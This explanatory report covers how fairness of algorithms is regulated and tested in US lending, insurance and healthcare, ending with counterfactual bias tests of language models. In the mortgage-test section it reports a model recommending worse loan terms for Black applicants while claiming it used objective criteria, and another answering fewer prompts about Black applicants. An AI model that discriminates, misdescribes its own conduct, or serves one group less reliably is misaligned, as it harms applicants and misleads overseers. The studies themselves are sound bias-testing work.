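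Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis, so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise. Two other organisations filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts in October. They also object that the new rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

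Consumer Finance Monitor expects the Washington case to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may agree with the CFPB. If the courts instead strike down the rule, lenders that had already relied on it will have some protection, because ECOA shields those who follow an official rule in good faith even if a court later finds it invalid.

### What remains under housing and state law

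The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged, as LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out. A bank could therefore use the same model for mortgages and car loans but face the three-step test under federal law only for the mortgages. Building a separate, less carefully tested model for car loans would make little sense, so large banks may keep testing everything. A company that offers only credit cards or student loans has less reason to do so.

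State law fills part of this gap. In July 2025, Massachusetts settled claims against the student-loan company Earnest under consumer-protection and fair-lending laws. The state's allegation about the default rate at applicants' colleges fits the three steps quite well. Earnest could have answered that the rate helped to predict repayment, and the state could have replied that an applicant's own income and debts would do so with less disparity. Earnest settled without admitting the claims, so no court tested these arguments. The settlement binds Earnest and is a warning to other lenders, but it doesn't establish how large a disparity is unlawful in Massachusetts.

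Every state also has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the federal version, which many states follow, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Gillis and colleagues argue that this test differs from disparate impact in ways that could help either side. An applicant would not need to produce an alternative model. But if a court counted every benefit of automated lending, such as faster decisions and lower costs, almost any model would pass. A fairer comparison would count only the benefits the lender would lose by switching to the alternative, which in the loan example means eight correct decisions.

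These state laws have large gaps, since seven states exempt most lenders and 21 exempt insurers. At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission once used its power over unfair practices against a car dealer accused of discrimination. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency, too, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

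### Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination

Colorado tried to create a broader duty for AI with its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, which covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about loans, insurance, healthcare and several other matters. The Act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. It would also have required deployers to assess each system's impact every year. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the Act with a disclosure law in May 2026, before the duty took effect.

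Opponents claimed that the duty was unconstitutionally vague. In US law, a statute can be void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it as they like. The loan example partly supports this claim. The Act specified no measure and no minimum disparity, so a lender whose approval ratio was 0.80 could not have known from the text whether it had to act or how much accuracy it should give up. The Act offered a defence to organisations that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but neither sets a limit on disparity.

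If the Colorado Act's duty of "reasonable care" was too vague to enforce, the same could also be said of the disparate-impact test, which US lenders followed for almost 50 years without a fixed number. Courts apply "reasonable care" all the time in negligence cases, and the Act covered only treatment or impact that was already unlawful. The new part of the Act was the range of organisations it covered. A bank has a compliance department and decades of examinations to guide it, while a small company that buys a scoring tool may have neither. A precise test would have helped such a company much more than a general duty.

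Disclosure is easier to comply with, and it can help an individual. An applicant who learns that software played a part in her refusal may find an error in her data and ask for a correction. But a notice about her own case won't show how the software treats her group. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in Colorado, but the state dropped the duty that would have prompted developers and deployers to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

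### Rules that specify how to test

Colorado's separate insurance law, SB 21-169 (2021), is more precise. It covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories and shopping habits, and of the algorithms that process it. Insurers set prices according to expected claims, so the law allows some price differences between groups. Broadly, it forbids a worse outcome for a protected group when the disparity exceeds what the correlation with losses and costs can reasonably explain. Suppose one group's claims cost 5% more on average, but an insurer using a model charges its members 12% more. The insurer could justify 5 percentage points of that difference and would have to explain the other 7.

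Colorado's first regulation under this law, for life insurers, took effect in November 2023 and requires a governance programme with written policies and someone responsible for them. The state extended it to car and health insurance in October 2025. A draft regulation from September 2023 would also require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices while allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. Insurers that found a statistically significant difference of at least five percentage points in approval rates, or 5% in the price of the same amount of cover, would have to run further tests to find out which data caused it.

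This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a particular outcome. An insurer that approved 92% of White applicants and 85% of Black applicants would have to investigate. One that approved 92% and 88% would not, even if the four-point gap came from a variable it didn't need. The regulation was still a draft in 2025, so insurers could use the method but did not have to.

New York's financial regulator took the opposite approach in Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which applies the three steps to underwriting and pricing. An insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on a protected group must look for a legitimate and fair explanation. If it has one, it must still search for a less discriminatory variable or method that meets its needs. The letter lists several measures, including the ratio of approval rates, and the regulator expects insurers to test before they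 use a system and regularly afterwards. The letter sets no minimum disparity, so the insurer with the four-point gap would have to consider whether the gap was disproportionate, and two insurers could reach different conclusions. The letter is guidance on how the regulator reads existing law, so it creates no new offence.

Such guidance may matter more in insurance than in banking. One vendor told Black and colleagues that insurers did not regularly test for bias and would not start unless required to. That is a single opinion, but it is consistent with the fact that insurers never had federal fair-lending examinations.

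Singapore's Veritas method, which covers both industries, turns the country's FEAT principles into a series of questions. The firm states what its system is for and who could be harmed, checks its data and model for bias, measures the disadvantage to each group, justifies any use of personal attributes and plans how to monitor the system. Free software calculates the measures and had its last major update in June 2023. The firm chooses which measure matters and how much disparity it can justify. A careful bank could use Veritas to discover that home ownership caused most of its racial disparity, but the method would not require it to remove that input. The US organisation Consumer Reports published a standard in 2026. Like Veritas, it applies only where a company or regulator adopts it.

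US banks also follow federal guidance on model risk, the danger that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The 2011 guidance focuses on whether models work, so it calls for banks to validate and monitor them but does not prescribe a test for bias. Burlingham's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* reports that, at about the time of the credit rule, the banking agencies revised the guidance to be more flexible and based on principles.

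| Rule | Who tests | Measure | Disparity that requires action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's draft insurance regulation | Life insurers | Approval rates and prices by estimated race | Five percentage points in approvals or 5% in price, if statistically significant | Published September 2023, still a draft in 2025 |
| New York's circular letter | Insurers | Insurer chooses, with suggestions | Any that is disproportionate | Guidance issued July 2024 |
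| Veritas | Financial firms in Singapore | Firm chooses | Any that the firm can't justify | Voluntary, software updated June 2023 |
| US model-risk guidance | Banks | None for bias | None for bias | Revised in 2026 |

Colorado's and New York's approaches would work better together. A threshold like Colorado's could determine when insurers must investigate, and New York's third step could guide what they look for. Insurers would still need a rule on how much accuracy to give up, which neither state provides. Black and colleagues interviewed lenders' staff, several of whom wanted a regulator to set that figure, even though it would limit their own discretion.

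## Healthcare: equal performance, disclosure and the use of race

Rules for clinical tools address whether a tool works equally well for different groups, whether its maker discloses how it was built and tested, and whether it uses race as an input. A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. The US care-management tool that predicted spending did not use race, yet it ranked sick Black patients too low. A company could fully disclose how its tool works even if the tool misses more cancers in one group. When researchers removed race from the standard kidney-function formula, its errors became less equal across groups.

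### What developers and hospitals should test

BS 30440, a voluntary standard that the British Standards Institution published in 2023, covers healthcare AI products from the first idea to monitoring after launch. An outside auditor can check a product against the standard's criteria, which include clinical benefit, safe integration into clinical work and socially equitable outcomes. The institution's summary gives no numerical limit for differences in outcomes between groups.

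TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for research papers on models that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis. Collins, Moons and colleagues published it in 2024. A paper that follows it describes known health inequalities between groups, explains any steps the researchers took to make the model fair, and reports performance for key subgroups with margins of uncertainty. The checklist sets no standard for how well the model must perform.

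It also leaves the choice of performance measure to the researchers. Suppose a sepsis alert ranks patients equally well in two groups, so that in each, a patient who develops sepsis has an 80% chance of scoring higher than one who doesn't. If scores in the second group are lower overall, the hospital's single cut-off might catch 75% of cases in the first group and only 55% in the second. A paper that compared only the rankings would not show this difference.

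The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that developers test on data that represent the intended patients and report results by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The guidance is not binding, but developers have a reason to follow it because the FDA decides whether they can sell the device. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023 and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. Some developers may have given the FDA more than they published, but a hospital choosing a device would not have seen the unpublished information.

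The FDA is still working out its approach to newer systems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

The main US guidance for hospitals comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. Their joint document of September 2025 recommends that hospitals ask vendors whether a tool's data represent the hospital's patients and whether anyone has tested the tool for bias, and that hospitals monitor the tool once it is installed. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum disparity.

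### How many hospitals check

Many hospitals were not doing these checks before the guidance appeared. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data, but only 44% had used that data to check for bias. About 29% of all hospitals therefore used predictive models and had tested them locally for bias.

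Hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to test locally, so those least likely to test were often those with the least money. The answers are self-reported, and "evaluated for bias" could mean anything from a full comparison of error rates to a brief look at the data. A federal brief on the 2024 survey reported that a much higher share, about three-quarters, evaluated models for bias. Some of that increase may be real, but neither figure shows how good the tests were.

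A small hospital may have too few patients to run a useful test. In the sepsis alert study described earlier, about 3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital with 3,000 stays a year, 300 of them by Black patients, would see about ten sepsis cases a year among Black patients. If the alert caught six of the ten, its true detection rate for Black patients could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Such a hospital has to combine its data with other hospitals' or rely on the developer's tests, which makes disclosure important.

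### The US model-card rule

Nong and colleagues found that 79% of the hospitals using predictive models got them from the developer of their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a programme that certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Nearly all acute-care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software.

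In January 2024, ONC (2024) made transparency about predictive tools a condition of certification. From January 2025, certified software that came with such a tool had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes, which together became known as a model card. HIMSS, a health-technology association, says in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) that the rule applied to any technology that supports decisions by using relationships learned from data, whatever the level of risk.

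The card identified who had built and paid for the tool, and described its purpose, intended patients and known risks. It also described the training data and how the developer had validated the tool and would maintain it. Several entries on bias required the developer to disclose whether race, ethnicity, sex or age was an input, how well the training data represented different groups, what the developer had done to make the output fair and how fair the predictions had been in tests.

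A hospital choosing a sepsis alert could use these entries to question the developer. For example, if the developer had trained the alert at two city hospitals with few older patients, a rural hospital with many older patients would have reason to ask for further tests. But the rule did not prescribe a fairness measure, and developers could comply while marking several entries as unavailable, including results from other hospitals' data.

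The requirement applied only to predictive tools that a developer of certified software supplied as part of its own product. The rule did not require anyone to fill in a card for an alert that a hospital bought from another company and connected to its records. Developers of certified software also had to manage the risks of their own predictive tools, including risks to fairness.

ONC removed both requirements in its final rule of October 2026. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the rule's publication date as 28 October and its main effective date as 28 December, so the model-card requirement was still formally in force in early December. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed cutting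 34 and kept many of those, but it still removed the model card.

### ONC's reasons and California's objections

ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. The December 2025 proposal gave more detailed reasons for dropping the model card. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered those reasons in a February 2026 letter (California Department of Justice, 2026).

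ONC's first reason was that the cards went unread. ONC (2025) cited developers as saying that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them. It also reported finding no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.

Bonta replied that hospitals want this information. His office began an inquiry into healthcare algorithms in August 2022 and found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased. Vendors often treated the details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. He also cited a March 2025 CHAI survey with more than 150 responses, in which about 90% of respondents rated AI transparency as important.

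This evidence shows that people want information, but not that they used the cards, and CHAI's members probably favour transparency more than other organisations do. ONC's evidence is also weak, because nobody systematically recorded who read the cards, and low readership at the bedside would not prove them useless. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that some commenters on the proposal said the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee tools. Such a team might read a card once before a purchase and again after a major update, while a clinician on a night shift would have little reason to open it.

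ONC's second reason was that the expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 it had estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models. By the end of 2025 it had found no published evidence that the cards had improved hospitals' choices. But the cards had been available to hospitals for less than a year, and a hospital that signed a five-year contract in 2024 would not yet have had a chance to switch models. ONC's finding was a good reason to commission a study before deciding whether to keep the rule.

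The third reason was that developers of certified health records had to disclose information that other companies selling similar tools did not. Bonta called this a "lowest common denominator" argument and pointed out that nearly every hospital uses the certified software, so even a partial rule reaches a large part of the market. ONC's complaint still has some merit, because a hospital comparing two sepsis alerts might have received a card for only one. Removing the requirement treats the two companies equally, but the hospital may now have no card for either alert. ONC said it lacked the legal power to apply one policy to all similar technologies.

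Finally, ONC argued that the requirements were expensive and discouraged innovation. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports the government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model card alone cost.

Bonta objected that the savings for developers would become costs for hospitals. A developer can write one card for hundreds of customers, whereas each hospital must now request the information itself. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

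ONC also cited a January 2025 executive order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Bonta replied that an agency must still justify a rule when there is an executive order. He acknowledged that cards can be inadequate or misleading, and mentioned a Texas settlement with a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims about its products. He wanted ONC to improve the cards instead of abolishing them. An independent check on a few key entries, such as error rates by group, would have addressed his concern better than a longer card.

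Monitoring is now largely up to hospitals too. Nonalgorithmic contrasts this with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The public learned these figures because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, obtained the government's records through a lawsuit.

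ONC's final rule left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic. Many decision-support tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the main remaining federal protection for those tools.

### Race in the kidney-function formula

Doctors usually use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. The estimate, called eGFR, is in millilitres of blood filtered per minute, adjusted for body size. A direct measurement is more accurate but takes hours.

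In the studies behind the older formulas, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The developers therefore raised the estimate for Black patients. They suggested that greater average muscle mass explained the difference, though the evidence for this was weak. The widely used 2009 formula for a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre is:

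eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.8, this gives an eGFR of 17.4 if he is not Black and 20.2 if he is. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower. The non-Black patient could therefore start immediately, while the Black patient would have to wait until his kidneys got worse.

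In 2021, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published a new formula without race, in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. For the same range of creatinine in men, it is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Both men now score 18.5 and qualify. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new formula that September. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black patients who would have qualified earlier and credit them with the lost time. The Associated Press reported that by mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received credit, averaging two years each, and over 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

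These are large benefits, but the new formula does not make the errors equal. Inker and colleagues compared estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 people who had not been part of the data used to develop the formulas. The table gives the median error in each group:

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
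| 2009, with the race adjustment left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

If equal performance were the only aim, the old formula would be the best of these. It overestimated Black patients' kidney function, while the new one slightly underestimates it. Which error does more harm depends on the decision. An overestimate can delay a referral or a place on the transplant list, while an underestimate can lead a doctor to reduce a chemotherapy dose too far or stop a healthy person from donating a kidney.

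Other objections to the race adjustment cannot be measured in an error table. Race is a social category, and the formula offered only two options, so the estimate for a patient with one Black parent could differ by 16% depending on which option a clerk had recorded. Muscle was supposed to be the reason for the adjustment, but the adjustment was the same for a muscular Black athlete and a frail Black patient of the same age and sex.

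A better measurement can reduce the need to choose. The level of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that among formulas that omit race, those using both substances were more accurate than those using only one and had smaller differences between groups. The additional test costs more and not every laboratory offers it, so a hospital could reserve it for decisions in which a small error matters, such as transplant eligibility or the dose of a toxic drug.

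### When a tool without race is less fair

Leaving race out can also hurt the patients it is meant to protect, especially when other data are less complete for one group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 300 of whom have a family history of a cancer. Patients with this history have a 12% risk of the disease, and the rest have a 3% risk. Doctors have recorded the history for 270 of the 300 patients in group A but only 100 of the 300 in group B, perhaps because patients in group B had less access to care.

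Patients with no recorded family history now have an average risk of 3.4% in group A and 5.0% in group B. A model that cannot use group membership gives all of them the same estimate, 4.3%. If the hospital offers screening at 4.5%, none of them gets it, although the average risk among the 900 in group B is above that threshold. Those 900 would qualify under a model that used group membership. Asking everyone about their family history would be better still, since it would identify the 200 people in group B whose risk is 12%.

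Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found a similar problem with real data on colorectal cancer. Recorded family history was less informative for Black participants, and a model without race underestimated their risk. Khor and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after treatment. Their model without race or ethnicity missed 12% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3% among non-Hispanic White patients. Adding race and ethnicity improved several measures of fairness, including the share of missed cases.

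Rules should therefore not ban race as an input outright, or allow it whenever it improves accuracy. A developer that wants to use race should test the tool with and without it, report both kinds of error for each group, and explain why it cannot measure the underlying factor directly. In the kidney formula, race was a proxy for something a second blood test could largely measure. In the cancer models, it partly compensated for poor records, and fixing those may take much longer than adding a blood test.

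### What federal discrimination law still requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. HHS's 2024 rule under that section, at 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to patient care decision support tools, including paper charts and formulas as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they find.

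The text of the rule does not define "reasonable efforts". HHS's explanation of the rule lists several things it may consider:

- the organisation's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or changed it
- whether the developer had told it about possible discrimination
- whether it has a process for evaluating tools

A large hospital that has customised a sepsis alert should expect closer scrutiny than a small clinic that uses one as sold. If a hospital discovered that its laboratory still used the 2009 kidney formula, switching to the 2021 version would be an obvious way to reduce the risk. The rule does not ban race as an input or require a statistical test. A hospital might satisfy the rule by keeping a list of its tools, asking vendors about their inputs and reviewing the relevant research, without comparing error rates.

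This duty overlaps only partly with the problem of unequal performance. For example, a search for racial inputs would have missed the spending-based care-management tool, which the duty would cover only if it used another listed characteristic, such as age. HHS's explanation also excludes patient scheduling from the definition of these tools. Bonta's letter describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted missed appointments and led to more double-booking of disadvantaged patients. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to such an algorithm, but the duty to look for risky tools probably would not.

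Eliminating the model card makes the duty harder to carry out, as Bonta warned, because the card disclosed whether a tool used race or age. It could also weaken the duty, since HHS may expect less of a hospital whose vendor gave no warning about possible discrimination. The hospital should still ask the vendor, because HHS also considers whether the hospital has a process for checking its tools.

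In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS confirmed in a notice of 1 June 2026 that it would not enforce those provisions but would continue to enforce the protections covering race, colour, national origin, age, disability and other forms of sex discrimination. The duties on decision-support tools therefore still apply to those characteristics.

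A second change in 2026 affects discrimination claims based on a tool's effects. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's Title VI regulations had also prohibited neutral practices with discriminatory effects. On 23 July 2026, HHS removed that prohibition with immediate effect, arguing that it went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to balance outcomes by race.

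Suppose a hospital uses a spending-based tool that unintentionally passes over sick Black patients. Under the old regulations, HHS could have acted on the effect alone. Patients could not have sued on that basis, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce the effects rule. HHS now needs evidence of intent. Statistical disparities still count as part of that evidence, so a hospital that found the disparity and kept using the tool without a good reason would be in a weaker position than one that never knew. This gives a cautious hospital a reason not to test for disparities, although section 92.210 still requires it to make reasonable efforts on tools that use the listed characteristics.

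The Title VI rule left 92.210 in place but may narrow how it applies to race. Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that it only has to reduce the risk of intentional discrimination. A patient could reply that Section 1557 is a separate law, and that a duty to reduce the risk of discrimination "resulting from the tool's use" makes little sense if it covers only deliberate acts. HHS's announcement does not address this question. Claims about age, disability and sex depend on other statutes, which the Title VI rule does not change.

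The changes make an explicit adjustment for race legally riskier for a hospital than unequal error rates between races. A lawyer can see without any data that a formula that adds 16% for Black patients treats people differently by race. A cancer model that omits race and misses four times as many recurrences among Hispanic patients looks neutral, and it would be very hard to prove that anyone intended the result. Hospitals therefore have a legal incentive to remove race from their tools even where this makes predictions worse for minority patients.

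## Testing the model's advice and the decisions people make with it

Removing race from a tool's inputs achieves little if the tool reads free text. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read a whole medical note or loan file, where a name, pronoun or address may reveal who the person is. Because a list of inputs won't show how the model uses these details, a tester can run a counterfactual test, changing only the person's stated or implied identity and checking whether the output changes.

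A tester can also compare outputs for real groups of people, using group fairness measures, or look at what staff decide after they see the output. These approaches can give different results for the same system. The US care-management tool that predicted spending would have passed a counterfactual test on race, because race was not one of its inputs, even though the tool was biased against sick Black patients. A bank's model might pass both the counterfactual test and the group comparison, while its loan officers still treat one group's borderline applications more generously.

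### How a counterfactual test works

US doctors give patients from racial and ethnic minorities less pain relief than White patients. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models do the same. Their method shows the usual steps:

1. Write a case with a gap for the patient's identity. One of theirs describes a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the left side, vomiting and blood in the urine, which suggests a kidney stone.
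2. Fill the gap with each identity. The case can state it ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or imply it with a name, such as Lakisha Washington. Four races and two sexes make eight versions.
3. Ask for an answer that a computer can compare, such as a pain rating from 0 to 10 and a type of painkiller.
4. Send each version several times, because a model's answers vary at random.
5. Within each case, compare the answers for every identity with those for a reference patient, here a White man.
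6. Average the differences, estimate their uncertainty and allow for the number of comparisons.

The repeats in the fourth step matter because a model can give different advice on the same case. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 invented cases through a clinical model ten times each without changing anything. When two runs of the same case were compared, their recommendations for the patient's care differed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

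A tester who finds that a new name changes 9% of a model's answers may therefore have found only random variation. The tester can just as easily miss a real difference. Suppose a model recommends an opioid in 50% of runs for a White patient and 40% of runs for a Black patient with the same symptoms. Two runs for the White patient disagree 50% of the time, and two runs for the Black patient disagree 48% of the time, an average of 49%. If the tester compares one run for each patient, the two runs disagree 50% of the time, only one percentage point above that average. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a difference in treatment adds only its square to the rate of changed answers, so the ten-point difference here (0.10) adds one point (0.01). Comparing how often the model recommends the opioid for each patient would reveal the full ten points and show which patient is disadvantaged.

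The number of cases also limits what a test can find, however often the tester repeats them. Young and Matthews began with six cases of their own. Even if all six had shown a difference in the same direction, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 3%, which is too high when a test makes seven comparisons. They therefore relied mainly on 50 other cases that a clinician had written for an earlier study.

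### A mortgage test and an emergency-room test

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, turned 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 into 6,000 prompts by giving each application three credit scores and describing the applicant as either Black or White. They asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate, given details such as the loan amount, the property's value and the applicant's income and debts. The main results come from GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's most advanced models when the researchers ran the test in April 2024.

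The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. Lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points would have had the same effect. Differences were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points, and the interest rate was 0.47 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest to an average loan over 30 years. When the researchers asked the model whether it would discriminate in assessing loans, it answered that it relied on objective criteria.

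They also tried subtler signals of race and two instructions meant to reduce bias:

| What the prompt contained | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest-rate gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Name associated with Black or White people | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| City with many or few Black residents | Not significant | 0.06 |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None detected | 0.14 |
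| Race stated, with an instruction to follow fair-lending laws | About 2.5 | About 0.25 |

The name and city results are more relevant to lenders, which would rarely tell a model an applicant's race. The results for the instructions are encouraging because a lender could easily add a sentence to its prompt. But it would have to test the new prompt, since the sentence about the law worked less well than the plainer one.

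Bowen and colleagues repeated the test that stated applicants' race on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all seven recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants, compared with nearly all of those about White applicants. Leaving out the missing answers without reporting them would hide the fact that the model served one group less reliably.

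In the largest clinical test, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They were more likely to recommend scans such as CT or MRI for patients with high incomes, and more likely to recommend no further tests for patients with low incomes.

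According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ groups roughly six to seven times as often as for other groups. Changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

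It is harder to say who was worse off in this study than in the mortgage test. A Black patient whom a model sends for urgent care may get help sooner or may have a procedure they don't need. A counterfactual test can show that identity changed the answer, but someone with medical knowledge has to judge which answer was right, so Omar's team also compared the models' recommendations with doctors' judgements.

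### What tests of newer models have found

Companies have since replaced most of those models, and several tests from 2026 found much smaller differences. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applications, consumer credit and emergency patients, varying only the names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

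Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a smaller Google model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. These figures are consistent with a true gap against Black applicants of at most about 0.8 percentage points, less than the 1.3 points Bowen and colleagues found using names.

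Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with several settings, and collected 58,080 answers. None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. When they corrected for each model separately, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. In the clinician-written cases, nearly every difference in pain ratings was reliably smaller than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise. In the six cases Young and Matthews wrote themselves, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid.

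A finding of no bias is more convincing if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether their test could by adding artificial disparities to their data on emergency patients. It recovered 0.48 of an added disparity of 0.50, but could not reliably detect one of 0.10. A provider that reports "no bias found" should also report how large a disparity its test could reliably detect.

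Other results from 2026 are less reassuring. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found widespread bias by sex and race in how language models prioritise emergency patients. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models for hiring bias and found that its direction had reversed between generations, with newer models favouring Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. A bank or hospital therefore can't assume that a new version of a model is biased in the same way, or against the same group, as the old one.

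The choice of model can also affect the advice far more than the patient's identity does. In the study by Young and Matthews, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose for the same White male patients ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model. A model that treats every group equally could still lead a hospital to give all of them too much or too little pain relief.

### What a name tells the model

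Names can indicate class as well as race, so a model that offers worse terms to an applicant called Jamal than to one called Greg may be responding to the income or education the names suggest. Individual names can also have odd effects. In the pain study, one of Google's models rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than that of a White man called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher than that of a White man called Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker as the reference, they might have concluded that the model underrated White men's pain.

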